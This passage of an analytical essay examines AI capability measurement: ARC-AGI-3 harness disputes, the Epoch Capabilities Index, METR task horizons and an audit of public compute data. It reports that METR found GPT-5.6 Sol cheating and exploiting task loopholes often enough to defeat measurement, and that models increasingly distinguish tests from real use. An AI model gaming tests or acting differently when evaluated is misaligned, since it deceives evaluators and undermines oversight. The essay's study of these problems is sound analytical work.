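TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning effort and its own memory features beat Astra at maximum effort without them by 34 points. It also found that news coverage, including TNW's own, had widely compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's launch table listed the two scores side by side, with a footnote about Astra's harness. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent, still far above Sol.

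OpenAI had argued in July that the Standard harness was unfair to its models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the history raised Sol's score on the published games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI stood to gain from the result, but its explanation is plausible, because the people who set the human baseline could remember their earlier reasoning.

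ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it tests every developer's model under the same conditions, and because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should cope with those conditions. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now lists results from both harnesses. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter score is closer to what customers will experience.

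ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which leaves out anyone who gave up. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent on the published games.

### Joining tests on one scale

Because individual benchmarks saturate, forecasters need a way to connect old tests to new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that the score p a model gets on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

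p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, defined as the capability at which a model would score 50 percent, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise around that point. Each model has one value of *C*, and each benchmark has its own *D* and *a*. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the published scores at once. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, as long as enough models have scores on more than one.

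Suppose there are two benchmarks, an old one and a new one, and a is 0.1 for both. The calculation then goes as follows.

1. Model A takes both and scores 73 percent on the old test and 27 percent on the new one. Its odds of success, as natural logarithms, are +1 and −1. The difference of 2, divided by 0.1, makes the new test 20 points harder.
2. Put Model A at 150, which fixes the old test's difficulty at 140 and the new test's at 160.
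3. Model B takes only the new test and scores 65 percent. The logarithm of its odds is about 0.6, so it stands 6 points above the new test's difficulty, at 166.
4. The formula predicts that Model B would have scored 93 percent on the old test.

Model A connects a test that Model B never took to one that Model B did take. The formula also shows why a nearly saturated test is a poor guide. On a test of 41 problems with a at 0.1, going from 20 to 21 correct answers raises the estimate of C by about 1 point, while going from 39 to 40 raises it by about 7. A perfect score would put C at infinity, so the estimate would have to depend on other tests.

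Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports mid-September 2026 scores on the index of 166 for Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5 had scored 150 thirteen months earlier, a rise of nearly 15 points a year. Epoch estimates about 14 points a year since September 2024. The index is meant to track progress even as individual benchmarks saturate, and its trend stayed steady while several of them did.

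However, the scale has no meaning outside the tests. At a slope of 0.1, fifteen points multiply the odds of success by about 4.5, but nobody knows how many points separate Astra from AGI. What the index measures can also change without the curve showing it. Developers rarely run new models on old tests, so comparing GPT-4 with Astra requires a chain of models in between. If newer benchmarks reward long coding jobs and older ones rewarded exam knowledge, the index will still join them smoothly, because it assumes that a single capability lies behind both.

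Epoch's separate indexes for mathematics and software suggest that this assumption is only roughly true. Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. In most generations, Anthropic's models have done better in software than their overall index would predict. Astra's two-point overall lead therefore depends on the mix of tests. In OpenAI's own launch table, a rival composite from Artificial Analysis put Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra, 65.7 to 61.2. Artificial Analysis changed its tests the same month, and *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026) gave both models 53.

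Hardy and colleagues tested the assumption of a single ability on their leaderboard of six benchmarks. They compared several statistical models by how well each predicted answers it had not seen, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A statistical model with one general ability reached 0.90, and adding a specific ability for each benchmark raised this to 0.95. They also rated, from 0 to 1, how far a single trend with model size could be trusted across the benchmarks and developers in their data. The rating was 0.53 for ordinary scores and 0.97 for the estimated general ability. This is a good reason to prefer an index like Epoch's to a plain average, at least for written tests like these six.

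### What the scores stand for

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. A test can fall short by covering too little of that ability or by rewarding something else. A strict SWE-bench test that depends on guessing a function's name rewards something else, as does a harness whose memory handling changes a score by 37 points.

Hardy and colleagues found signs of the second fault across the whole leaderboard. In every statistical model they tried, answers to some questions were still correlated after they accounted for the abilities that the statistical model included. Those questions must share something else, perhaps a format or a topic, so a benchmark of a thousand such questions contains less information than its size suggests. The identity of an AI model's submitter explained about 9 percent of the variation in scores that matters for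 rankings, more than the AI model's design did. They conclude that a leaderboard ranking is a claim about hidden abilities, and that few people who publish a ranking have checked that claim.

The first fault is harder to diagnose because someone has to decide what the full ability includes. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that AI research has never had a shared concept of intelligence. As a result, he says, judgments of progress have often made sense only within one research program, and the meaning of "intelligence" has shifted as machines succeeded at tasks people had thought required it. He illustrates this with four conflicting opinions of recent AI, from a claim that GPT-4 was an early form of AGI to Yann LeCun's remark that current systems are not as smart as a house cat. Nguyen thinks the speakers were using "intelligence" to mean different things,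 such as breadth of performance or the ability to plan.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and it designed ARC-AGI-3 to show where AI still falls short. Before the launch, its researchers expected that AI would need more actions than people even when it solved a game. Under the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but did not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

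ARC Prize said in advance that a saturated score would not prove AGI, so it would be unfair to accuse it of moving the goalposts. But anyone who cited low early scores on ARC-AGI-3 as evidence that AGI was far off has to accept later high scores as some evidence that it is nearer.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes uneven performance in leading systems, which answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count objects in a picture or recover from basic errors in long pieces of work. It also reports that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in scoring. Correcting the answer keys would solve neither problem.

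### Whether flawed tests can still be evidence

Defenders of the argument from measurement can reply that no single benchmark has to be perfect, since dozens show the same trend. This is a strong reply to the complaint about errors. The errors in FrontierMath and the strict tests in SWE-bench mostly lowered scores, so they understated progress. Fixing FrontierMath left the models' ranking much the same, and Astra's improvement over its predecessor was larger on the newest software flaws than on the old ones.

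The reply also holds that when experts find and publish errors, that shows people can check the field. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro five months after recommending it, while the public waited years for an accurate account of SDI's interceptor tests. OpenAI adds that such flaws are getting easier to find because AI models can now inspect thousands of tests and attempted solutions. But SWE-bench Verified was the standard measure of AI coding for eighteen months before OpenAI published its audit, and three of the best-known benchmarks had errors in a sixth to two fifths of their problems. Less prominent benchmarks probably don't have far fewer errors.

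Keeping a benchmark's problems secret reduces contamination but makes errors harder to find. Anyone can check SWE-bench's public tasks, but those tasks can also end up in a model's training data. Secrecy makes FrontierMath's problems safer from contamination, but it also meant that almost nobody outside Epoch and OpenAI could have found the errors in them. FrontierMath Erdős largely avoids this tradeoff because its problems were unsolved when Bloom chose them, so a model had no answers to memorize, and a computer can check any proof. Few other fields have many important unsolved questions whose answers a machine can verify.

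Agreement among benchmarks is weaker evidence when they have the same limitations. Companies train on much of the same public text, so contamination would tend to raise scores on many benchmarks together. Most benchmarks have also used short, text-only tasks that are easy to mark and that human experts could do better than the models. Greg Burnham of Epoch argued in May 2026 that the next generation will have to give up at least one of these features. Task horizons, for example, are measured with longer tasks. Together, the existing benchmarks are good evidence that AI is improving fast at problems whose answers a computer can check, but much weaker evidence about work that takes human judgment to mark, which is a large part of what people mean by AGI.

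## Measuring AI by the length of the tasks it completes

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests AI models on software tasks and reports the result as a length of time instead of a percentage. The measure has no maximum, but METR can still run out of long tasks. Journalists have compared METR's chart to Moore's law, which proponents of the RMA liked to cite. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's chart, unlike Moore's law, does not plot direct physical measurements. Each point is a statistical estimate that other analysts can criticize and improve.

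### How METR computes a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It has six steps.

1. Collect tasks that a computer can mark. The original suite had 170. The shortest take a programmer a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Converting data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a trading program run thirty times faster on graphics chips takes about eight.
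2. Time skilled people on the tasks. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts. (The geometric mean multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root, so one very slow attempt counts for less than it would in an ordinary average.)
3. Run the AI model about eight times on each task and record how often it succeeds.
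4. Fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
5. Find the length of task at which the curve crosses 50 percent. This is the model's 50 percent horizon.
6. Plot the horizons of successive models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fit a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

The curve in step 4 is

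p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the 50 percent horizon. If t equals h, the formula gives one half. The exponent β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. A computer searches for the values of h and β that best match the model's results.

Unlike the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR sets the difficulty of a task beforehand, based on how long it takes a person. It can therefore report results in minutes and hours, which anyone can understand, but these results are misleading unless human time is a good guide to how hard a task is for a machine.

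### Fifty percent and higher standards

A 50 percent success rate is a low standard for most work. On the original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two numbers determine the whole curve. In the formula, the odds of success are (h / t)^β, and an 80 percent chance means odds of 4 to 1, so (289 / 27)^β = 4 and β is about 0.585. The other rows of the table are calculated from that value.

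| Chance of success | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 99% | About 7 seconds |
| 90% | About 7 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 31% | About 19 hours (four times the 50% horizon) |

Claude Opus 4.5's success rate in the bottom row is higher than a constant rate of mistakes would predict. Under that assumption, which Fogelson and colleagues used in their simple model of task length, it would finish only about 6 percent of tasks four times as long as its 50 percent horizon. Its 80 percent horizon would also be about an hour and a half, which is longer than the measured one. Claude Opus 4.5 fails more short tasks than that simple model predicts and completes more long ones, so the time a task takes a human cannot be the only thing that makes it hard for Claude.

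The 99 percent row is probably wrong, because it relies on the fitted curve staying accurate far from the data that determine its middle. In the results that Kwa and colleagues published, several older models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, scored about 100 percent on tasks that take people up to 30 seconds. It would be strange if a later and better model could manage only seven seconds. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because, as it explains on its chart page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the estimate would need many more short tasks and a few broken ones could distort it. It expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the trends at 50 and 80 percent, which have been very similar so far.

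That expectation is reasonable, but Claude Opus 4.5 gives some reason to doubt it. In 2025 the 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5 the 80 percent horizon was nearly eleven times shorter, so its 50 percent horizon had improved more than its 80 percent horizon.

How much this matters depends on the consequences of failure. A programmer can discard bad code and ask again, but Parnas objected to SDI's missile defense software because its first real use would be its only one. Very few of METR's tasks penalize a single mistake, and none involves an opponent. For military uses in which an error is irreversible, even the 80 percent horizon therefore probably overstates the length of task that AI can be trusted to complete.

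The 50 percent success rate at a model's horizon is also an average across tasks, and the model's chance on any one task may be much higher or lower. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole suite. In 83 percent of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60 percent they would expect if attempts were independent. Trying again therefore helps less than the headline figure suggests, but a user who learns which tasks a model can do may be able to rely on it for those.

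### The series and its three doubling times

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, known as Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows five of these models.

| Model | Release | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
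| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 34 minutes | 2 hours 1 minute |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The estimates for single models are very uncertain. The 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on the enlarged suite runs from under three hours to over twelve. The trend is more certain than the individual estimates, because much of the error is common to all the models. If the one-hour tasks in the suite are unusually easy for AI, every model's estimated horizon is longer, and the trend line moves up without becoming steeper.

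People quote three different doubling times for this series, mainly because they include different models and, to a lesser extent, because they use different suites. The last column is calculated from the one before it.

| Models included | Original suite | Enlarged suite | Growth per year, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
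| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time of about seven months covers the whole period since GPT-2. Kwa and colleagues first estimated it at 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240. METR could not run the oldest models on the enlarged suite, so the 196 days in that column uses their old values. The doubling time of about four months is based on models released since 2023. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already described a possible acceleration to that rate in 2024. The 89 days covers only models released since 2024. It is the least secure of the three, because the enlarged suite includes just eleven models that were state of the art when released, and it also produces the most dramatic forecasts.

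The change of suite made the trend steeper, even though most of the tasks stayed the same, because older models did worse on the new suite and recent ones did better. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models that METR had measured on both suites. A doubling on the original suite corresponded to growth of about 2.3 times on the enlarged one, although the estimate is uncertain and the true figure might be close to two. Forecasters therefore can't safely combine results from the two suites, and METR says that the enlarged suite probably measures a slightly different quantity.

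An error in METR's curve fitting also affected the January figures. The error was in the regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes when there are few data. METR (2026) reports that correcting it in March cut the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and those of older models by less. At a doubling time of three or four months, a 20 percent cut amounts to little more than a month of progress.

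The series continued upward after January. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached roughly 11 to 12 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. In October, Nguyen and Fithian described the plot as ending there.

These results are a rough test of premise 3, that the trends are regular enough to predict later results. In the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 11- or 12-fold. The seven-month trend that METR published in March 2025 implied growth of less than fourfold, and the faster rates in the table imply 7-fold and 17-fold. The forecast of continued exponential growth was right, but the seven-month trend underestimated that growth by a factor of about three. A forecast that progress would stall would have been less accurate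 still.

### An argument that the curve levels off

Kwa and colleagues suggested that growth had been faster since 2024 partly because developers had begun using reinforcement learning to train models to carry out long sequences of actions. They thought this might continue to speed up progress, or it might be a one-time gain, and growth would slow once developers had exhausted it. Ge, Bastani and Bastani developed the second possibility in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026).

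They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons METR measured over time for 15 leading models on the original suite, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was June 6, 2025. The curve fitted the data better than METR's exponential, with a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for the exponential.

This comparison favors the S-curve more than it should. Ge and colleagues measured error in minutes, so nearly all of the error comes from the latest models, which have the longest horizons. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 50% error counts equally for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues tested it on the same data they used to fit it. They concede all of this and say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to prove that progress is ending.

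Their S-curve makes a prediction that later results can test. Such a curve reaches half its maximum at its inflection point. METR's estimates for the best models around June 2025 were about 100 minutes, so the ceiling should be near 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes on the same suite. METR published that result in December 2025, before the date of the paper, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the true value could have been below the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence against the curve. Raising the ceiling by 55 percent, the amount GPT-5 gained from the change of suite, brings it to about five hours, less than half of what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved. Progress therefore did not follow a single S-curve that had already passed its midpoint by June 2025.

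METR had given a reason to expect this. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The same problem affected the curves for reinforcement learning.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which an AI system's horizon is the product of its base ability from pretraining and the reasoning ability that developers have added since o1. Each ability follows its own S-curve. When several S-curves are multiplied together, a new one can rise as an old one flattens, so the product keeps looking exponential until the last one flattens. They estimate that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning ability would pass its own in June 2026. They conclude that exponential progress will end unless someone finds another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

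Results up to May 2026 can't refute this, because its forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026. METR has added no points since May, so its series doesn't cover the period when the two forecasts diverge. The Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising at its usual rate in September, which is some indirect evidence against a slowdown. But the index uses a different scale, and a few months would be too short to reveal a gradual slowdown.

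The idea is also compatible with a long run of further progress. Moore's law continued for decades partly because engineers kept replacing methods that had reached their limits. A curve fitted to past horizons can't show whether developers will find a successor to reasoning. The exponential forecast also assumes that breakthroughs will keep arriving about as often as they have.

### Too few long tasks, and too few people timed on them

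METR needs tasks that the best models fail about half the time, and it has almost none left. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the enlarged suite take a person 16 hours or more. For a model like Claude Mythos Preview, the task length at which the fitted success rate falls to 50 percent is at or beyond the edge of the data, and the results on a couple of tasks can change the estimate a lot. Some analysts now leave such models out when they fit the trend, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does. That avoids unreliable points, but the fit will be slow to show any change among the strongest models.

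Longer tasks are expensive to make because someone has to design a project that takes a professional a week, find a way to grade it automatically, and pay several professionals to attempt it. Even in its existing suite, METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian count 29 percent of all the tasks as relying on an expert's estimate because METR could not get valid timings.

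Measured times have problems as well:

- METR counts only successful attempts, and on the longer tasks more than half of the attempts often failed. If the people who gave up would have needed longer, METR's times for those tasks are too short, and the models' horizons are too short as well.
- When METR applied its own method to the people it had hired, their 50 percent horizon came out at about an hour and a half, although METR was paying them for up to eight hours per task. METR considers this artificially low, because its pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early on a hard task and moving to another. It does show how far the payment rules can affect a human baseline.
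- On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. The objection is partly fair, since METR's employees timed themselves on the shortest tasks and most of the contractors had attended highly ranked universities. But the original suite drew on more than 800 timed attempts, which is more than most benchmarks use for their human comparison.

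An error that made every task look twice as long as it is would double all the horizons and leave the doubling time unchanged. An error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task is more serious, because it changes the slope. Kwa and colleagues found an example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, whose developers had asked engineers to guess how long each problem would take. The guesses for the easiest group came to about 4 minutes, but METR's contractors took about 33 minutes on average for the four they tried. Weak models can solve only easy problems, so these guesses made their horizons too short, and the doubling time came out at around 70 days, about half the figure from METR's own tasks for models from the same year. METR now estimates most of its longest task times in a similar way, so the slope at the top of the chart could be too steep or too shallow.

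### When human time is a poor guide

Nguyen and Fithian tested the method's central assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalyzed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks using a flexible curve. The assumption held fairly well for most lengths, but between 2 and 30 minutes the curve was nearly flat, so a half-hour task was scarcely harder for AI than a two-minute one. Improving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both appear as the same tenfold jump on METR's chart.

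When the two statisticians hid some groups of tasks and predicted the results on them, their curve did better than METR's on every measure they tried. The improvement came mostly from models of GPT-4's generation, whose horizons fall in the flat region, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same estimates.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their estimates of each model's general ability on the suite, which they did not convert to minutes, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly after rescaling. So the chart is a good record of how much models have improved at these tasks, which is what premise 3 needs. The minutes on its axis are less trustworthy, though they lead people to think of an AI as a worker who can handle an afternoon's job. Nguyen and Fithian add that nobody knows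 whether the relation between time and difficulty continues beyond the longest existing tasks. Another flat stretch could make horizons rise sharply without much improvement in ability, and a steep one could make progress appear to stop.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the length of the tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but could not settle on a number. METR (2026) reports that it detected cheating, meaning breaking the rules or exploiting a loophole in a task, more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. METR searches for cheating automatically, and several people then check the suspicious attempts, so even a computer-marked test suite depends partly on human judgment.

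R&D World reports three estimates of the 50 percent horizon, which differ in how they count cheating attempts. METR's usual rule counts them as failures, which gave about 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). The interval is so wide because discarding the attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks. Counting cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR said it did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

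Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest would put it far ahead of both. The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to a year and a half of progress at a doubling time of four months. The usual rule, which gives no credit for shortcuts, is the most cautious. It may understate Sol's ability, since a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the task honestly, but an employer who wants the work done properly has no reason to give credit for the shortcut. The choice of rule depends on whether one wants to know what the model could do or what it will do when given a job.

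### What METR says the measure does not show

In January 2026, one of the method's main developers wrote in a post for METR (2026) that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support. A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person five hours, but the most common misreading is that the AI can work alone for that long. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

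A two-hour task, in METR's measure, is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours without knowing the project. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with maintainers on a few repairs to METR's own software. One repair took the software's maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and overall the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The AI models' results fitted the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. The horizons would therefore be several times shorter if measured against experienced employees.

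The chart also does not cover intellectual work in general, because METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but expects the horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found little correlation between how long video-understanding tasks take humans and how often AI succeeds at them, and concluded that the measure was not sound for that field.

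METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate every job, since most jobs involve other people and have goals that a program can't score. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness," such as a changing environment, a scarce resource or a mistake that cannot be undone. The average task had about three, and each additional one lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points after accounting for task length. Models improved at about the same pace on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, but no task had more than eight kinds of messiness, while writing a good research paper would have at least nine. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) adds that reinforcement learning works best with automatic scoring, so developers may have improved models faster on tasks like METR's than on others.

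The chart also has no point that would mark the arrival of AGI. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do everything an expert can, however long it takes, would have an infinite horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so progress would have to become faster than exponential for AGI in that sense to arrive. Anyone who expects AGI before then has to choose a finite horizon, such as a month of work, and argue that it would be enough.

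## Who takes the measurements and who can check them

Anyone with an account can test a released AI model by giving it a set of problems and marking its answers, whereas no outsider could test an SDI interceptor. Access to released models is the best support for premise 2, that outsiders can check AI progress against public numbers. But outsiders can't learn from this access how much compute a developer used to train a model, or what the developer's unreleased models can do.

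### Checking released models

Nonprofits do much of the independent testing, and outsiders can repeat at least part of their work. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects published scores from others. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Epoch's Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks and put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Anyone can recalculate such an index if the scores are public. When Todd wrote, Epoch had not released an official figure for Claude Mythos Preview, and outsiders were making their own estimates.

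ARC Prize tests different companies' models on games it keeps secret, and scored Astra at 62.7 percent under its standard conditions. It also publishes some games, so OpenAI could run its own tests when it disputed how ARC Prize measured its models.

METR measured Claude Mythos Preview's task horizon at 16 hours or more. METR accepts no payment for evaluating companies' models, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens. Nguyen and Fithian could refit METR's curves from its results on each task, but repeating the measurements would mean hiring professionals to attempt the tasks again.

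The UK and US governments have their own evaluators, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers let both test some models before release under voluntary agreements. AISI also provided the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, in which Bengio and colleagues found that most measures for managing AI's risks were still voluntary.

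CAISI needs no agreement to test models that anyone can download, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In May 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that Costa considers a good example of design. Like Epoch, CAISI estimated an underlying ability from many scores, but it also kept the software around the model and the number of tokens it could use fixed, included secret tasks, and reported what the work cost.

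### Compute and ability in the same model

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the public figures he needed did not fit together, so he audited them instead. His record ends on August 12, 2026, and covers 144 dated events, such as releases, test results and corrections, and 62 AI systems. Of the systems, 27 are closed, which people can use only through the developer, and 35 are open-weight, which anyone can download.

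Costa's main finding concerns joint observation, which means having both measurements for the same system. He found seven models with figures for both training compute and task horizon. A forecaster needs such models to estimate how much ten times the training compute lengthens the task horizon. Without them, the forecaster is like a doctor who knows the ages of one group of children and the heights of another. She can't work out how fast children grow, however large the groups are, because she doesn't know both the age and height of any one child. The breakdown in the table follows from Costa's totals.

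| Public figures available | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute and METR horizon | 7 | 0 |
| METR horizon only | 19 | 0 |
| Training compute only | 1 | 35 |
| Total | 27 | 35 |

The sample has no compute estimates for 19 closed systems, including every closed model from 2026. The best models therefore have horizons but no compute figures, and the reverse is true of the models that outsiders can examine most freely. Costa warns that these gaps are not random, because they depend on which companies choose to disclose and when.

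A line through the seven remaining points looks smooth, but it can't show what lengthened the horizons, because the models come from a narrow period and developers were also changing their data, training methods and use of inference compute.

METR's trend avoids this problem because it plots horizons against release dates, which are public for every model. But the trend covers years in which developers were rapidly increasing compute. To predict what would happen if that growth slowed, a forecaster needs the relationship between compute and horizons, for which Costa found seven data points. Aschenbrenner needs it too, because he infers ability from effective compute. Developers may have much fuller records, as Costa notes, but outsiders can't use them to check a forecast.

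### One main source

Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record, 52 (73.2 percent) come from METR's horizon measurements. He calculates that the record is only about as diverse as one drawn equally from 1.85 sources. This matters because results from one program can share its mistakes. For example, the error in METR's curve fitting lengthened the horizons of several recent models at once. Costa praises METR for documenting its limitations, and says the real problem is that there is no overlapping program to use in estimating METR's particular biases.

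METR's 73.2 percent share partly reflects how Costa chose and counted results. METR had measured 26 of the systems in his audit, but he counted 52 METR results, so he appears to have counted each model's 50 and 80 percent horizons separately. Counting each model once would reduce METR's share to about 58 percent. He also included only ten benchmark results from anyone else, a tiny fraction of those publicly available. Costa says that the percentages describe his audit and not the whole field. METR does dominate the measurement of task horizons, but it is much less dominant in benchmark scores generally.

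### Replacing one version of a test with another

Costa also examined how to compare results when the developers of a test replace it. He fitted a straight line:

g(new score) = α + β × g(old score)

Here g is the scale used for the scores, such as a logarithm. If the slope β is 1, the new version shifts every model's score by the same amount on that scale, and a simple correction joins the two sets of results. With any other slope, the new version also stretches or shrinks the differences between models.

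For the seven models METR had measured on both of its suites, the slope was 1.206, with a 95 percent interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out one model at a time gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275. A slope of 1.206 is enough to explain why METR's doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days on the original suite to 89 on the enlarged one, since 109 divided by 1.206 is 90.

The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only seven models. Costa calculates that with seven models, the chance of detecting a real difference between the slope and 1 (the statistical power) reaches 80 percent only if the difference is about 25 percent or more. For a difference as large as the one he observed, the chance is 63 percent. Detecting a 10 percent difference would take about 31 models measured on both suites.

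He repeated the exercise with six models that had taken both MMLU, the multiple-choice test, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope depended heavily on the scale:

| Scale | Slope |
|---|---|
| Log odds | 0.98 |
| Probit (a similar S-shaped scale) | 1.04 |
| Plain percentages | 1.31 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.98 |

Log odds treat a rise from 90 to 95 percent as about equal to a rise from 50 to 68. That seems sensible for a score that can't exceed 100, but Costa argues that it doesn't make log odds the only correct choice. A slope of 0.98 also isn't good evidence that the true slope is 1, because the statistical power in this case is about 6 percent, barely above the 5 percent chance of a false alarm. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and more answer options, so the two tests may not measure quite the same ability.

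The audit is a preprint by a single author. Costa selected its 62 systems and lists four others that he knew he had left out. His fits also treat the older scores as exact. Another analyst's selection would produce different percentages but would probably show the same lack of compute figures for leading closed models, since OpenAI was already withholding them when it released GPT-4 in 2023.

Costa's suggestions include repeatedly testing one fixed panel of open-weight models. Evaluators who ran this panel on every new version of a test could see how the scale had changed, without needing a developer's permission.

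### Figures that only developers can produce

Outside tests of released models don't measure how far AI already does the work of AI researchers, which is one of the most important questions for AGI forecasts. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes direct evidence from within companies.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an index of automated research. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, at AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads," it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic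 rated its own work from internal records, including Slack messages, and put 26 percent of it at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic found no area at AL5.

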